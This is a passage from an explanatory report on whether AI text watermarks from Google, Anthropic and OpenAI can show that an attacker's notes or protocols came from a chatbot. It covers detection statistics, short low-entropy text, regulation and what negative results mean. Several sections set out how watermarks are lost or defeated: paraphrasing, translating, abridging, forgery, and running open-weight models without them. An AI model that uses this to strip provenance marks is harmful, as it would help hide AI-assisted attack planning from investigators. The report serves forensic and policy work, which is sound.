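The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (November 2025) found a text watermark at Google but none at Anthropic or OpenAI. ChatGPT answers from the 2025 cases described above would therefore have had no watermark. A year later, all three companies had a text watermark or were introducing one, largely because of new European rules.

Google now applies SynthID to most of the text its AI systems generate, according to Information Age.

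Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). The company first added the watermark to new models, then to older ones. By December 2026, *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models whose text carries the watermark in Anthropic's own products worldwide. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the sampling settings.

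OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only in the European Union. Developers elsewhere can turn it on for some OpenAI models, where it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

### What a positive result identifies

A reliable positive shows that a model using a particular key probably generated at least part of the text. This supports the first of the four claims and partly supports the second. The result points to a company, but not necessarily to one model. Google notes that models that split text into tokens the same way can share a watermark and a detector.

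A positive also doesn't show that the model supplied the ideas. Suppose a baker asks Claude to translate his grandmother's French recipe, which calls for eleven folds. The translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every English word, but the eleven folds came from his grandmother. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark and that a positive can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. OpenAI has similarly said of textGrain that a watermark can't show how much human judgment, editing or creativity went into a passage, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*.

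Watermark tests have a serious limitation in tracing attack methods, because the result would be the same whether a protocol was a chatbot's own answer or its translation of an extremist manual. Investigators would have to look at the content to tell the difference.

Mixed documents raise a similar problem. If a ten-page file tests positive, the watermarked part may be the introduction, and the page with the method may have come from a book. Investigators can test that page separately, but the test is weaker because there is less text.

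The watermark doesn't record the prompt or the date. At most, it sets an earliest date, because a file with Claude's watermark can't be older than Anthropic's first use of that key. It also can't show that anyone read the text or acted on it.

Whether a watermark could identify the user depends on how the company manages its keys. The published SynthID-Text scheme stores no message in the text, and Anthropic states that nothing in its watermark or key would reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by finding which key matches the text. They don't claim that any company does this, but no outside test could rule it out, so the public has to rely on the companies' assurances.

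Researchers have also shown that watermarks can be forged, so a positive result is weaker evidence when someone had the motive and ability to make a text look like a model's output.

### Who can run the test

Anyone with the right key and detection software can run the test on an ordinary computer, but the companies keep their keys secret and decide who may submit text. Anthropic offers detection in a private preview to eligible organisations, including law enforcement. In November 2025, Google's tool was open only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI accepts requests from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and that its tool doesn't reveal who the user was or what they asked.

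Without the key, even a specialist can struggle to tell whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) sent thousands of prompts to a Claude model that Anthropic had said was watermarked. None of the ten initial runs detected anything. A redesigned test found a pattern in that model and none in two controls, but the Claude model had refused 44 percent of the requests. The refusals clustered in a way that broke the rules set in advance, so the planned result was inconclusive. In a separate check, an unwatermarked model produced an equally large shift. Desyatirikov could choose the prompts and collect as many answers as needed, which an investigator with one seized page cannot do.

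An investigator who doesn't know which chatbot to suspect has to ask each company in turn, because Claude's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. Each company also sets its own threshold, and Nemecek and colleagues found that none had disclosed how it calibrated its detector. They warn that a person whose text is wrongly flagged could challenge the result only through the company that ran the test. A company facing lawsuits over an attack, as OpenAI is over the Florida State University shooting, would also benefit if its detector failed to link its model to the attacker's notes.

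### Searching thousands of seized files

A false positive rate that is tolerable when checking one document can make a detector useless for searching a hard drive. Suppose police seize 10,000 files of about 400 tokens each, and the model wrote only one of them. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector will wrongly flag about 100 files. If it detects 57 percent of watermarked texts, as in the SynthID-Text tests above, it also has a 43 percent chance of missing the model's file. Any given flagged file therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of being the model's.

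The same result means much more if police had a reason to test that file. Suppose police found it next to the attacker's equipment, and other evidence had already put the probability that the model wrote it at 50 percent. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 57 would raise that probability to 98 percent. An expert who presents one flagged file in court should therefore disclose how many others were tested.

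A stricter threshold reduces the risk of false positives. At z = 4, police would expect 0.3 false positives in 10,000 files, which still leaves about a 26 percent chance of at least one. To keep that chance to 1 percent, they would need a false positive rate of one in a million per file, or a z of about 4.75. The recipe with 130 favoured tokens out of 200 would then fall below the threshold, which would require 134. Checking the files against three companies' keys would triple the number of tests and require an even higher threshold.

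Short files can produce more false positives. In tests of another watermark, *OpenMarkX* (2025) used a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 200-token texts. The same threshold wrongly flagged 8.2 percent of 50-token texts and 22.4 percent of 25-token texts. A detector that used one threshold for every length could therefore wrongly flag thousands of brief notes on a phone full of them. Setting the threshold separately for each length kept the false positive rate at or below 1.2 percent.

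If an unwatermarked document scores high by chance, every copy of it on a laptop will score equally high, so investigators should count the copies as one result. Many correct positives will be unrelated to the attack, because people also use chatbots for job applications and homework.

For a long file, investigators can reduce the problem by using one half for the search and the other for confirmation. If the first half is flagged only by chance, the second is unlikely to be flagged too, provided it doesn't repeat the same passages. But each half contains less text, so this check will miss some genuine watermarks.

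## Can a watermark be found in a short technical protocol?

A watermark usually can't be found in a short protocol if the protocol is all the attacker kept. Detection requires many tokens where the model could easily have used different wording, and a protocol has few of them. The bread recipe is 66 words long, or roughly 80 tokens. The model could have written "diagonal" instead of "slanting", and it had some freedom in wording the clause about shocking the yeast. But much of any protocol consists of names of materials, units, and stock phrases such as "for 20 minutes", which have no good synonyms.

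### How much text the detector needs

Suppose a favoured-list watermark favours half the vocabulary at each step. Call a token free if the model had several good candidates for it, and assume for illustration that 80 percent of free tokens turn out to be favoured. The remaining tokens are fixed. The model would write them whatever the key, so half of them are favoured by chance. If f is the share of free tokens in a text of T tokens, the expected number of favoured tokens is

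g = 0.8fT + 0.5(1 − f)T = 0.5T + 0.3fT

Chance alone would give 0.5T, with a standard deviation of 0.5√T. The expected score is therefore

z = 0.3fT / (0.5√T) = 0.6f√T

and setting z to 4 gives the length needed:

T = (4 / 0.6f)² ≈ 44.4 / f²

The detector needs about 45 tokens if every token is free, but about 1,111 if only one in five is. The required length grows as 1/f², where f is the share of tokens that are free, because fixed tokens add noise but no signal. A detector that could recognise and skip the fixed tokens would need only 44.4 / f tokens.

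| Share of free tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 | Tokens needed if the detector could skip every fixed token |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 45 |
| 50% | 178 | 89 |
| 20% | 1,111 | 222 |
| 10% | 4,444 | 444 |

If one token in five were free, the 80-token recipe would have an expected score of about 1.1. Unwatermarked text scores that high about one time in seven. At this length, three-quarters of the tokens would have to be free for the score to reach 4.

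The lengths in the table are also optimistic, because they only bring the average score up to the threshold of 4, so the detector would miss about half of watermarked texts. To catch 95 percent of them, it would need about 79 tokens if all were free and about 2,170 if one in five were. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of tokens needed but weakens the evidence. With one in five tokens free, allowing a false positive rate of 1 percent would reduce the length in the table from 1,111 tokens to 376.

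In another respect, the lengths may be too high, because real tokens are rarely completely fixed. Suppose each "fixed" token had a probability of 97 percent, and the watermark multiplied the odds of favoured tokens by 7.4, as in the main example above. About 55 percent of these tokens would then be favoured instead of 50 percent, and the length needed would fall from 1,111 to about 400. Whether a watermark can be found in a particular recipe therefore depends heavily on the model's exact probabilities. Anyone can calculate those for an open-weight model, but investigators would need the provider's help for a hosted model.

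Investigators can also combine texts. If an attacker saved 14 different 80-token recipes from the same chatbot, the recipes would together contain about the 1,111 tokens needed. But phrases that recur across recipes should count only once, and investigators would have to choose which recipes to include before seeing any scores.

### How often a model has a choice

*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that, more than 90 percent of the time, Llama and Mistral models doing routine tasks gave the most likely next token a probability of at least 0.5.

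Tsur and colleagues also worked out how strong a watermark can be in such text, for watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities on average and give each token a score of 0 or 1. If the most likely token can have a probability as high as λ, no such scheme can guarantee to raise the average score by more than about (1 − λ)/2 per token. That is 0.25 when λ is 50 percent and 0.015 when it is 97 percent. If unwatermarked text scores 0.5 on average, the formula above gives 64 tokens in the first case and nearly 18,000 in the second. These are worst cases, but they show why a better choice of favoured lists can't make a watermark easy to detect in a short text made up almost entirely of predictable tokens.

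SimplexWater, one of the two schemes in the paper, reaches this ceiling. HeavyWater avoids it by drawing its scores from a distribution in which very high values are rare but not negligible, so a single unlikely token can count for as much as many ordinary ones. On coding tasks with Llama 2 7B, switching from the favoured-list scheme to one of these two strengthened the evidence, measured as −log₁₀ of the p-value, by up to 250 percent. An improvement of that size would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.0000001. On financial questions, both schemes needed fewer tokens than competing schemes to reach a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. A provider has to adopt such a scheme before the attacker asks the question, because the watermark can't be added to an existing answer.

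### Tests on constrained text

The studies in this section tested news text, novels, general questions, translations and computer code, but no recipes or laboratory protocols. Code and translations are the nearest substitutes, because code has to run and a translation has to keep the original meaning. A chatbot writing a recipe from scratch probably has more freedom than in either task, so detection might be somewhat easier than the code and translation results suggest.

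*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) tests watermarks that models add while rewriting short Python functions. It uses Gumbel sampling, the scheme that did best in its comparison, and measures detection among the functions that still worked. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) tests the favoured-list scheme on news-like text and German-to-English translations.

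| Text | Tester | Model | Length | False positive rate | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-like text | Le and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Several sentences | 1% | 92% |
| Translated paragraphs | Le and colleagues | Gemma 2 4B | 8–10 sentences | 1% | 11% |
| Python functions | Fernandez and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.0 | 80 or 180 tokens on average | 0.1% | 3% |
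| Python functions | Fernandez and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.4 | 80 or 180 tokens on average | 0.1% | 29% |
| Python functions | Fernandez and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, all temperatures tested | 80 or 180 tokens on average | 0.1% | 0% |

The two averages for the functions come from two sets of programming problems. The fall from 92 to 11 percent between news and translations is too large to ignore, though the change of model may explain part of it.

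The result for the larger Llama model is more worrying, because its predictions were more certain and left less room for the watermark. A typical working function from it had a p-value of about 0.4, so unwatermarked code would score at least as high about four times in ten. If the same holds for the large models behind popular chatbots, tests on small models make detection look easier than it is. Raising the temperature of the 8B model helped detection, but the share of functions that worked fell from 92 to 71 percent. A provider would be unlikely to accept a similar loss of accuracy in recipes.

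In one example from Fernandez and colleagues, the original and watermarked versions of a short function for finding non-prime numbers differ almost only in their variable names, because that is where the model had a choice. In a recipe, the model's choices are mostly in the verbs, adjectives and explanations, which people drop first when they take notes.

Skipping predictable tokens has helped less than calculated. When Fernandez and colleagues tried it on passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens, it improved detection only in some settings, and by at most 20 percent. Literary prose has many tokens that are hard to predict, so there may have been little to gain from skipping the others. Their detector also had to estimate each token's entropy from the finished text, without the original passage that the model had rewritten.

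In tests on code by Le and colleagues, a scheme called SWEET, which watermarks and tests only high-entropy tokens, found 62 percent of watermarked functions, compared with 31 percent for the ordinary favoured list. But a smaller share of SWEET's positives were correct, 79.5 percent compared with 87.5 percent. If half the texts in the test were watermarked, SWEET wrongly flagged about 16 percent of human-written functions and the ordinary scheme about 4 percent. The likelihood ratio of a positive would then be about 4 for SWEET and 7 for the ordinary scheme. On translated paragraphs, SWEET did no better than the ordinary scheme.

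Le and colleagues got much better results by watermarking whole sentences. Their scheme, SeqMark, has the model write several versions of a sentence, uses the key to accept some and reject others, and keeps an accepted one. A sentence can have many suitable versions even if each token is fairly predictable once the sentence has begun. SeqMark detected all the translated paragraphs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. However, its detector needs the model and must recreate the sample sentences that the model produced for the original prompt. Investigators may not have that prompt after an attack. The watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use all work on individual tokens.

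Another way to make up for a weak watermark is to combine it with other evidence. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) tested detection on 100-token answers, half of them watermarked output from Gemma 7B and half written by people in response to the same prompts. Detection using the Gumbel watermark alone was correct for 90.4 percent of answers. Adding a classifier trained to recognise the model's writing raised this to 98.3 percent. For the 20 percent of prompts that left the model the least choice of words, the combination raised accuracy from 75 percent to more than 95 percent.

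These figures are accuracies, so they don't give the detection rate at a low false positive rate. If the errors were split evenly between the two groups, 90.4 percent accuracy would mean a likelihood ratio of only about 9, and 98.3 percent would mean about 58. Like other trained detectors, the classifier has no guaranteed false positive rate. Bahri and Wieting trained it on answers to general questions, so an investigator would need to know how often it flags human-written recipes.

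For the shortest texts, the best evidence comes from *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025). Wang and Shang had Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B continue news-like text for 4 to 20 tokens, and compared the median p-values of four watermarks over 200 samples. Their own scheme, WEPA, and the older EXP were consistently the strongest in these tests. Both take their random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of calculating them from the preceding tokens. The favoured-list watermark did worse. Half the texts gave weaker evidence than the median, though, and a few words of news leave far more choice of wording than "500 g of flour".

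### What better watermarks could achieve

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, studied whether a watermark can work reliably when the model has little choice of next token. Their watermark survives editing, and nobody without the key can detect it with a practical amount of computing. Earlier schemes with both properties needed entropy that grew with the size of the vocabulary. Theirs needs one bit of entropy at a constant share of tokens, however large the vocabulary is, which means that each of those tokens had a probability of at most one half.

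The scheme starts with a secret string of bits that looks random but can still be recognised after many of its bits have changed. A secret function also assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities:

- If the candidates have different bits, the software writes the one that matches the next bit of the secret string.
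- If they have the same bit, it writes either one at random.

For tokens with at least one bit of entropy, the candidates' bits differ at least a quarter of the time on average. These tokens therefore match the string at least five times in eight, while the others match only half the time. If one token in five has enough entropy, matches exceed one half by at least 2.5 percentage points. At that minimum rate, even a detector that had the string and counted matches would need 6,400 tokens to reach z = 4. Mazor and colleagues prove that detection works on long enough text, but that does not guarantee detection in an 80-token recipe.

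The watermark survives random replacement of almost half the tokens if learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as researchers believe. To survive random deletions as well, it needs either a kind of error-correcting code that nobody has yet built or an assumption that embedding errors are scattered at random, which Mazor and colleagues consider unrealistic for ordinary language. They also prove that the watermark survives some deliberate edits, but the proof relies on a less established assumption, and the share of edits tolerated shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the share of tokens with enough entropy. An earlier scheme works with even less entropy, but only if a large block of the text stays unchanged.

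OpenAI's textGrain has a similar problem with predictable text. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) analysed the token-by-token scoring detector proposed in textGrain's technical report, which sums the scores. Let Δ be the probability that the model picks something other than its likeliest token, and ε the share of tokens that keep their watermark after editing. For textGrain in its basic form, their result implies that the text must be much longer than 1/(εΔ)² tokens, the same square rule as for the favoured list. With Gumbel sampling and the best available test, the threshold is only 1/(ε²Δ).

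If Δ falls to a fifth of its value because the user asks for a recipe instead of an essay, the length of text needed for detection grows 25-fold for textGrain but only fivefold for Gumbel sampling. If editing then destroys half the remaining watermark, the length needed quadruples for both. These ratios describe how requirements grow in long texts, so they don't give the number of tokens needed for a particular recipe. But OpenAI's published detection rates come from more flexible text, and the ratios are a good reason not to apply those rates to a protocol.

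Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee find that the square rule applies to every detector for the basic form of textGrain. However, a different test would miss fewer watermarked texts as length increases. If textGrain's internal settings also grew with the length of the text, a better test could succeed where adding up scores fails.

### From the chat window to the notebook

The results so far are mostly for text exactly as the model wrote it. If an attacker pastes an answer into a file unedited, the results for code and low-entropy prompts are the most relevant. How much the attacker pastes makes a big difference. Chatbots often surround a recipe with an introduction, explanations and tips, where they have more choice of words, so a file with the whole answer may contain enough text for a test even if the recipe alone does not.

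Retyping adds errors, and with SynthID-Text each error disturbs the scores of up to five tokens. If a copyist changes 2 percent of tokens at random, about 90 percent of scores survive (0.98⁵), and the detector needs 1.2 times as much text. At 10 percent, only 59 percent survive, and the detector needs 2.9 times as much. Writing "grams" for "g" or leaving out "the" also disturbs scores, even though those tokens carried almost no watermark. Investigators must type out any handwriting before testing it, which may add more errors.

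Two of the studies measured damage of this kind. Wang and Shang randomly replaced, deleted or inserted tokens in 50-token texts. WEPA held up slightly better than the other schemes because its detector can realign the text with the secret sequence after a gap. Bahri and Wieting replaced 10 to 40 percent of tokens in 100-token texts and found that every watermark became harder to detect as the damage increased. A careful copyist would make fewer changes than that, but the changes would not be random.

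Abridging a protocol damages the watermark far more. The baker's note from the first section has about 25 tokens, and no five consecutive tokens match the original, so SynthID-Text would have nothing left to test. Even a watermark that didn't depend on the preceding tokens would need more than 25 tokens to reach z = 4 in the example above. The remaining tokens are also mainly numbers and names, which the model had least freedom to vary. Random deletion is a poor approximation of abridging because people taking notes keep the facts and drop the original wording.

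Rewording can remove a watermark even if the text stays long. When Bahri and Wieting had Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrase the watermarked answers, watermark detection was close to guessing. Detectors that look for other features of machine writing still reached about 70 to 80 percent accuracy. A person who rewrites a recipe by hand may keep whole sentences, so some of the watermark could survive, but none of these studies tested that. If a second chatbot does the rewording, its own watermark may replace the first, and the test would then point to that chatbot's company.

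If an attacker translates an English answer into French, every token sequence changes and a watermark based on those sequences is lost, just as it is after a complete rewording. Text that the chatbot originally wrote in French can carry a watermark, though the evidence may be weaker than in English. In a test on rewritten Wikipedia passages of 400 to 600 tokens, at a temperature of 0.8, Fernandez and colleagues found a median p-value of about 0.015 in English and 0.15 in French. At higher temperatures, the evidence in French became as strong as in English and then stronger, but the rewritten text strayed further from the original meaning.

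A company that holds a watermark key could measure all these losses by having its model write several hundred harmless recipes of different lengths, asking volunteers to copy, shorten, reword and translate them, and running its detector on the results. Before asking for a test, investigators would then know how likely the detector was to find a watermark in a document like theirs.

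## What does it show if no watermark is found?

A negative test shows very little unless most of the models the attacker might have used watermark their text and the detector usually finds the watermark in documents like the one in question. Let c be the share of plausible AI sources that watermark text, and s the detector's success rate on such text. If a model wrote the document, the probability of a negative result is

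P(negative | AI use) = 1 − cs

because a positive requires both a watermark and a detector that finds it. (The formula leaves out the small chance of a false positive on text from an unwatermarked model.) If no model wrote the document, the probability of a negative is 1 minus the false positive rate.

In two made-up cases, the odds before the test are even and the false positive rate is 1 percent. In the first, c is 0.3 and s is 0.4, so a document from a model would test negative with probability 0.88. A document written without a model would test negative with probability 0.99. The likelihood ratio is 0.88 / 0.99, or 0.89, so a negative result lowers the probability of AI use only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. In the second case, c and s are both 0.95, so a document from a model would test negative with probability 0.0975, and a negative result lowers the probability of AI use to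 about 9 percent.

| Share of plausible sources that watermark text (c) | AI use after a negative, s = 0.1 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 47% | 42% |
| 60% | 49% | 43% | 30% |
| 95% | 48% | 39% | 9% |

Failing to find a watermark is strong evidence against AI origin only if most plausible AI sources watermark their text and the detector reliably finds the marks. If the probability of AI origin was 50 percent before the test and only 30 percent of those sources use watermarks, a negative result from even a perfect detector would lower it only to 41 percent.

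"AI use" here means that a model produced the document's wording, perhaps with later changes, so the value of s must fit the document as investigators found it. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*, reports OpenAI's own tests of textGrain on 400-token passages. Detection fell from 92 percent to 66 percent when testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17 percent when they replaced up to a quarter. If every plausible source had a watermark that performed this way, finding no watermark would lower the probability of AI use from 50 percent to 7 percent for unedited text, 26 percent for text with a tenth of its words replaced, and 46 percent for text with up to a quarter replaced.

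Detection also depends on the language of the text. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, a Czech news report, gives OpenAI's detection rates as 42 to 69 percent for unedited text in European languages other than English. Short protocols are even harder to detect, and Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* mentions cooking recipes among the texts on which OpenAI's detector does significantly worse.

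### A near miss is different from a clear negative

The detector's score is also informative when the result is negative. Suppose the threshold is z = 4, and watermarked texts like the seized one would average 4, with a standard deviation of 1. A document that scores 3 tests negative, but that score is about 55 times more probable for a watermarked text than for an unwatermarked one. If 30 percent of plausible sources watermark their text, the likelihood ratio for AI use is 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 1, or about 17. Starting from even odds, this negative result raises the probability of AI use to 94 percent.

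A score of 0 would lower it to 41 percent, and the verdict would be the same. An expert who reports a negative should therefore give both the score and the typical score for a watermarked document of that kind. That second figure has to come from tests on other texts, preferably before anyone runs the detector on the seized document. Otherwise, the expert could easily choose a figure that suits the result.

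### A negative may rule out one model

Each company's detector detects only that company's watermark, so c should count only the sources whose detectors investigators have used. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 percent chance that no model wrote a recipe, a 10 percent chance that Claude did and a 40 percent chance that some other model did. Claude's detector, which in this example finds 80 percent of watermarked texts, returns a negative. The probability that Claude wrote the recipe falls from 10 to about 2 percent, but the probability that some model wrote it falls only from 50 to 46 percent.

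Finding no watermark is good evidence that Claude wasn't used, but weak evidence that no AI was used. As Claude becomes less likely, most of that probability shifts to the person having written unaided, and the rest shifts to other models. A newspaper that reported the result as "no sign of AI" would be badly misreading the test.

With several detectors, investigators can replace cs with a sum over the possible sources:

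P(negative | AI use) = 1 − Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here wᵢ is the probability that source i wrote the text, assuming some model did, and sᵢ is the chance that the detectors would find its watermark. For a source with no watermark, or whose detector nobody ran, sᵢ is zero. The formula also handles companies whose watermarks differ in strength, for which a single s would be misleading.

### Which companies watermark text

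Many companies that mark AI-generated images don't mark text, or haven't announced that they do. The table shows what the large providers had disclosed about marking text by early December 2026.

| Provider | Text watermark | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Worldwide, including through other companies' cloud services |
| Google | Yes | The Gemini app and website, at least |
| OpenAI | Yes, introduced from October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; for developers, only if they turn it on |
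| Meta and Microsoft | No published policy found in August 2026 | Unknown |
| Mistral | Signed the EU code on marking | Unknown |
| Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Not on the code's list of signatories in November 2026 | Unknown |

Anthropic has the widest coverage. It states that supported Claude models add the watermark even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, so another company's app built on Claude should produce watermarked text too. This coverage may not last. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, and it is still considering other approaches.

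OpenAI limits its watermark by region, and the lack of one in ChatGPT's answers outside the EU is probably the largest known gap. ChatGPT was the chatbot in most of the attacks and alleged plots described earlier where officials or lawyers named one. Nearly all the suspects in those ChatGPT cases lived outside the EU, where the same answers would still have no watermark today. Apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models are another gap unless their developers turn the watermark on. Officials never named the "AI chat application" in the Palm Springs case, so it could have been one of these apps.

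Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* found a Google statement that covers the Gemini app and website but doesn't settle whether developers who use Gemini in their own software get watermarked text. The same article found no specific text-marking policy from Meta or Microsoft as of 13 August. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta describes a research tool that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI, but this doesn't help trace written notes.

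The European Commission lists 103 organisations that have signed the code's section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories promise to mark content, but a signature doesn't show that a particular product already does so. A missing signature is even less informative, because a company can watermark its text without signing.

The date of the document matters as much as the provider. According to mvidmar, a personal newsletter, Google was still the only provider with a text watermark in operation in mid-2026. For most documents written before August 2026, c is therefore the probability that Gemini was the source. In the months after that, Anthropic added the watermark to its older models one by one, so investigators would need to know when each model gained it. Dating the document can also be difficult, because a file's creation date may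 be the date of a later copy.

### The models an attacker would plausibly use

Market shares are a poor basis for estimating c. Most people use chatbots for work, homework or recipes, and someone seeking help with an attack might choose differently. Such a person might avoid the large providers for fear of being reported, or after a refusal. Many of the known suspects did use ChatGPT, apparently through their own accounts. But as the earlier section explained, the known cases overrepresent people who left records, so we can't tell from them how common this practice is.

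Evidence from the case is a better guide to whether the source was watermarked. A Gemini subscription makes it more likely, and model files on a laptop make it less likely. Location matters because of OpenAI's regional limit. The difficulty of the protocol also matters, since almost any model can write a bread recipe but perhaps only a few could write a specialised method.

As a made-up example, suppose investigators think that if a model wrote the document, there is a 50 percent chance it was ChatGPT, 15 percent Gemini, 10 percent Claude, 10 percent another hosted model and 15 percent an open-weight model on the writer's own computer. Assume that only text from the first three can have a watermark, and that investigators can use all the relevant detectors, which find 80 percent of watermarked texts and have a combined false positive rate of 1 percent.

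| Where and when the text was written | Sources with a watermark | c | AI use after a negative, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, spring 2026 | Gemini | 0.15 | 47% |
| United States, December 2026 | Gemini, Claude | 0.25 | 45% |
| European Union, December 2026 | Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT | 0.75 | 29% |

A negative result is therefore much more informative about a recent European document than an American one, even though the detectors are equally good. If police then found an open-weight model on the European suspect's laptop, they might raise its share from 15 to 60 percent and reduce the others in proportion. That would lower c to 0.35, and the probability of AI use after a negative result would be 42 percent.

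The most cautious attackers are the hardest to assess. Someone who avoids hosted models is probably also more likely to rewrite the answer, so both c and s would be low. If c were 0.2 and s were 0.1, a negative result would leave the probability at almost exactly 50 percent. A suspect's caution is therefore not a reason to find a negative result reassuring.

### Why open-weight models usually have no watermark

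SynthID-Text and textGrain work only during sampling and leave the model's parameters unchanged, so whoever runs the model decides whether to add a watermark. Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, and developers turn it on by supplying a watermarking configuration that includes the keys. Without that configuration, the model's output has no SynthID-Text watermark.

Releasing an open-weight model with the watermark switched on would solve little, because users control the software on their own machines and could run the model without it. They would also have the key, because the software needs it to choose tokens. Google advises developers to keep their configurations secret so that others can't reproduce the watermark.

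A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own watermark with a secret key, so output from an open-weight model may still be watermarked. Investigators therefore need to ask who ran the model.

Researchers have tried to build watermarks into a model's parameters so that the marks don't depend on the sampling software. One method trains the model to respond in a recognisable way to certain trigger phrases. Dathathri and colleagues explain that this is mainly meant to reveal unauthorised use of a model. A developer can send a trigger phrase to a suspicious service and look for the response. But ordinary answers have no mark, so the method can't identify a recipe that the model wrote for somebody else. It might help if police had seized the model itself and wanted to know where it came from.

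A more relevant method trains the model to imitate watermarked text, so that its ordinary answers show the pattern without special software. However, people often train open-weight models further, for instance to answer in another language or on a specialised subject. If the new training text has no watermark, nothing in that training reinforces the pattern, so it tends to fade. A watermark in the weights could therefore survive in an unmodified copy but be weak or absent in an adapted one. Anyone interpreting a negative result would have to allow for both possibilities, with a separate value of s for each.

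How much open-weight models reduce c depends partly on what they can do. They have generally trailed the best hosted models by months rather than years, so an open-weight model may soon be able to write a protocol that only a hosted model can write today. This general gap matters less than whether open-weight models can do the particular task. The gap is irrelevant for the bread recipe, because small models that run on an ordinary laptop can write one. For a difficult protocol, investigators could give harmless tasks of similar difficulty to the open-weight models available on the relevant date. If all of them failed, a hosted model would become a more likely source, provided that a model was involved at all.

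### What the law requires for text

The most important rule for text watermarks is Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, older systems were given until 2 December by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU formally adopted on 29 June. Another firm, Cobalt, explains that material in circulation before August needs no mark, though the Commission recommends adding one where possible.

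The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes how companies can comply. Following the code is voluntary, but the underlying obligation is mandatory. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version requires a watermark in free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

An 80-token bread recipe would fall under that exemption if it were the chatbot's whole answer. If it were part of a longer answer, the code would require a watermark, but an excerpt of only the recipe might still be too short to test. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission's guidelines also exempt source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters. The law also exempts systems that only help with standard editing.

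Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Cybernews. But Desmarais points out that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a text watermark must work. The law can therefore raise c considerably while raising s much less. For example, a provider might comply with a watermark that works on essays but nearly always fails on protocols.

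Open-weight models are a weak point in enforcement. Lupa.cz reports that hundreds of them have no marking. A company that offers a free and open-source system in the EU can still have a duty to mark its output, because the AI Act's exemption for such systems doesn't extend to Article 50. Lupa.cz's claim that nobody can require marking is therefore too strong as a statement of law, but in practice regulators can't see what a person does with a model on a private laptop. Freshfields notes that the final code also softened the first draft's requirements for model-level marking, so developers are under less pressure to build marks in before release.

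The code should make negative results easier to obtain and interpret. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a standard way of sending queries or a shared detection service. Investigators could then check many companies' watermarks without approaching each company. Freshfields says police must get free access with no limit on volume. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, says only specialists will have access to detectors for free-form text because these are less reliable.

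The first draft of the code required internal logging "where necessary", but the final version makes it optional, so a provider may not have a stored copy to search when a test finds no watermark.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU rules, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. It requires large providers to put disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. An American chatbot can comply with it without watermarking its text, which is one reason c depends so much on the user's location.

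China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated text to carry a visible notice in many cases and a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside its contents. They encourage but don't require watermarks in the content itself. Someone who copies only the recipe from a Chinese chatbot's answer may leave both the notice and the metadata behind. But if investigators have the original file, they should check its metadata even after a negative watermark test, because the hidden label is supposed to include the provider's name or code.

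## Can writing style show that notes came from a model?

Writing style can show that several hundred words of unedited English prose probably came from a model, and sometimes which company's model. It reveals much less about a page of notes. Unlike a watermark, style doesn't depend on the provider, so investigators can test text from any model without a key. But people can write in the same style, so researchers have to measure how often a test flags human writing as a model's, and that rate depends heavily on whose writing they use.

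### What stylometry measures

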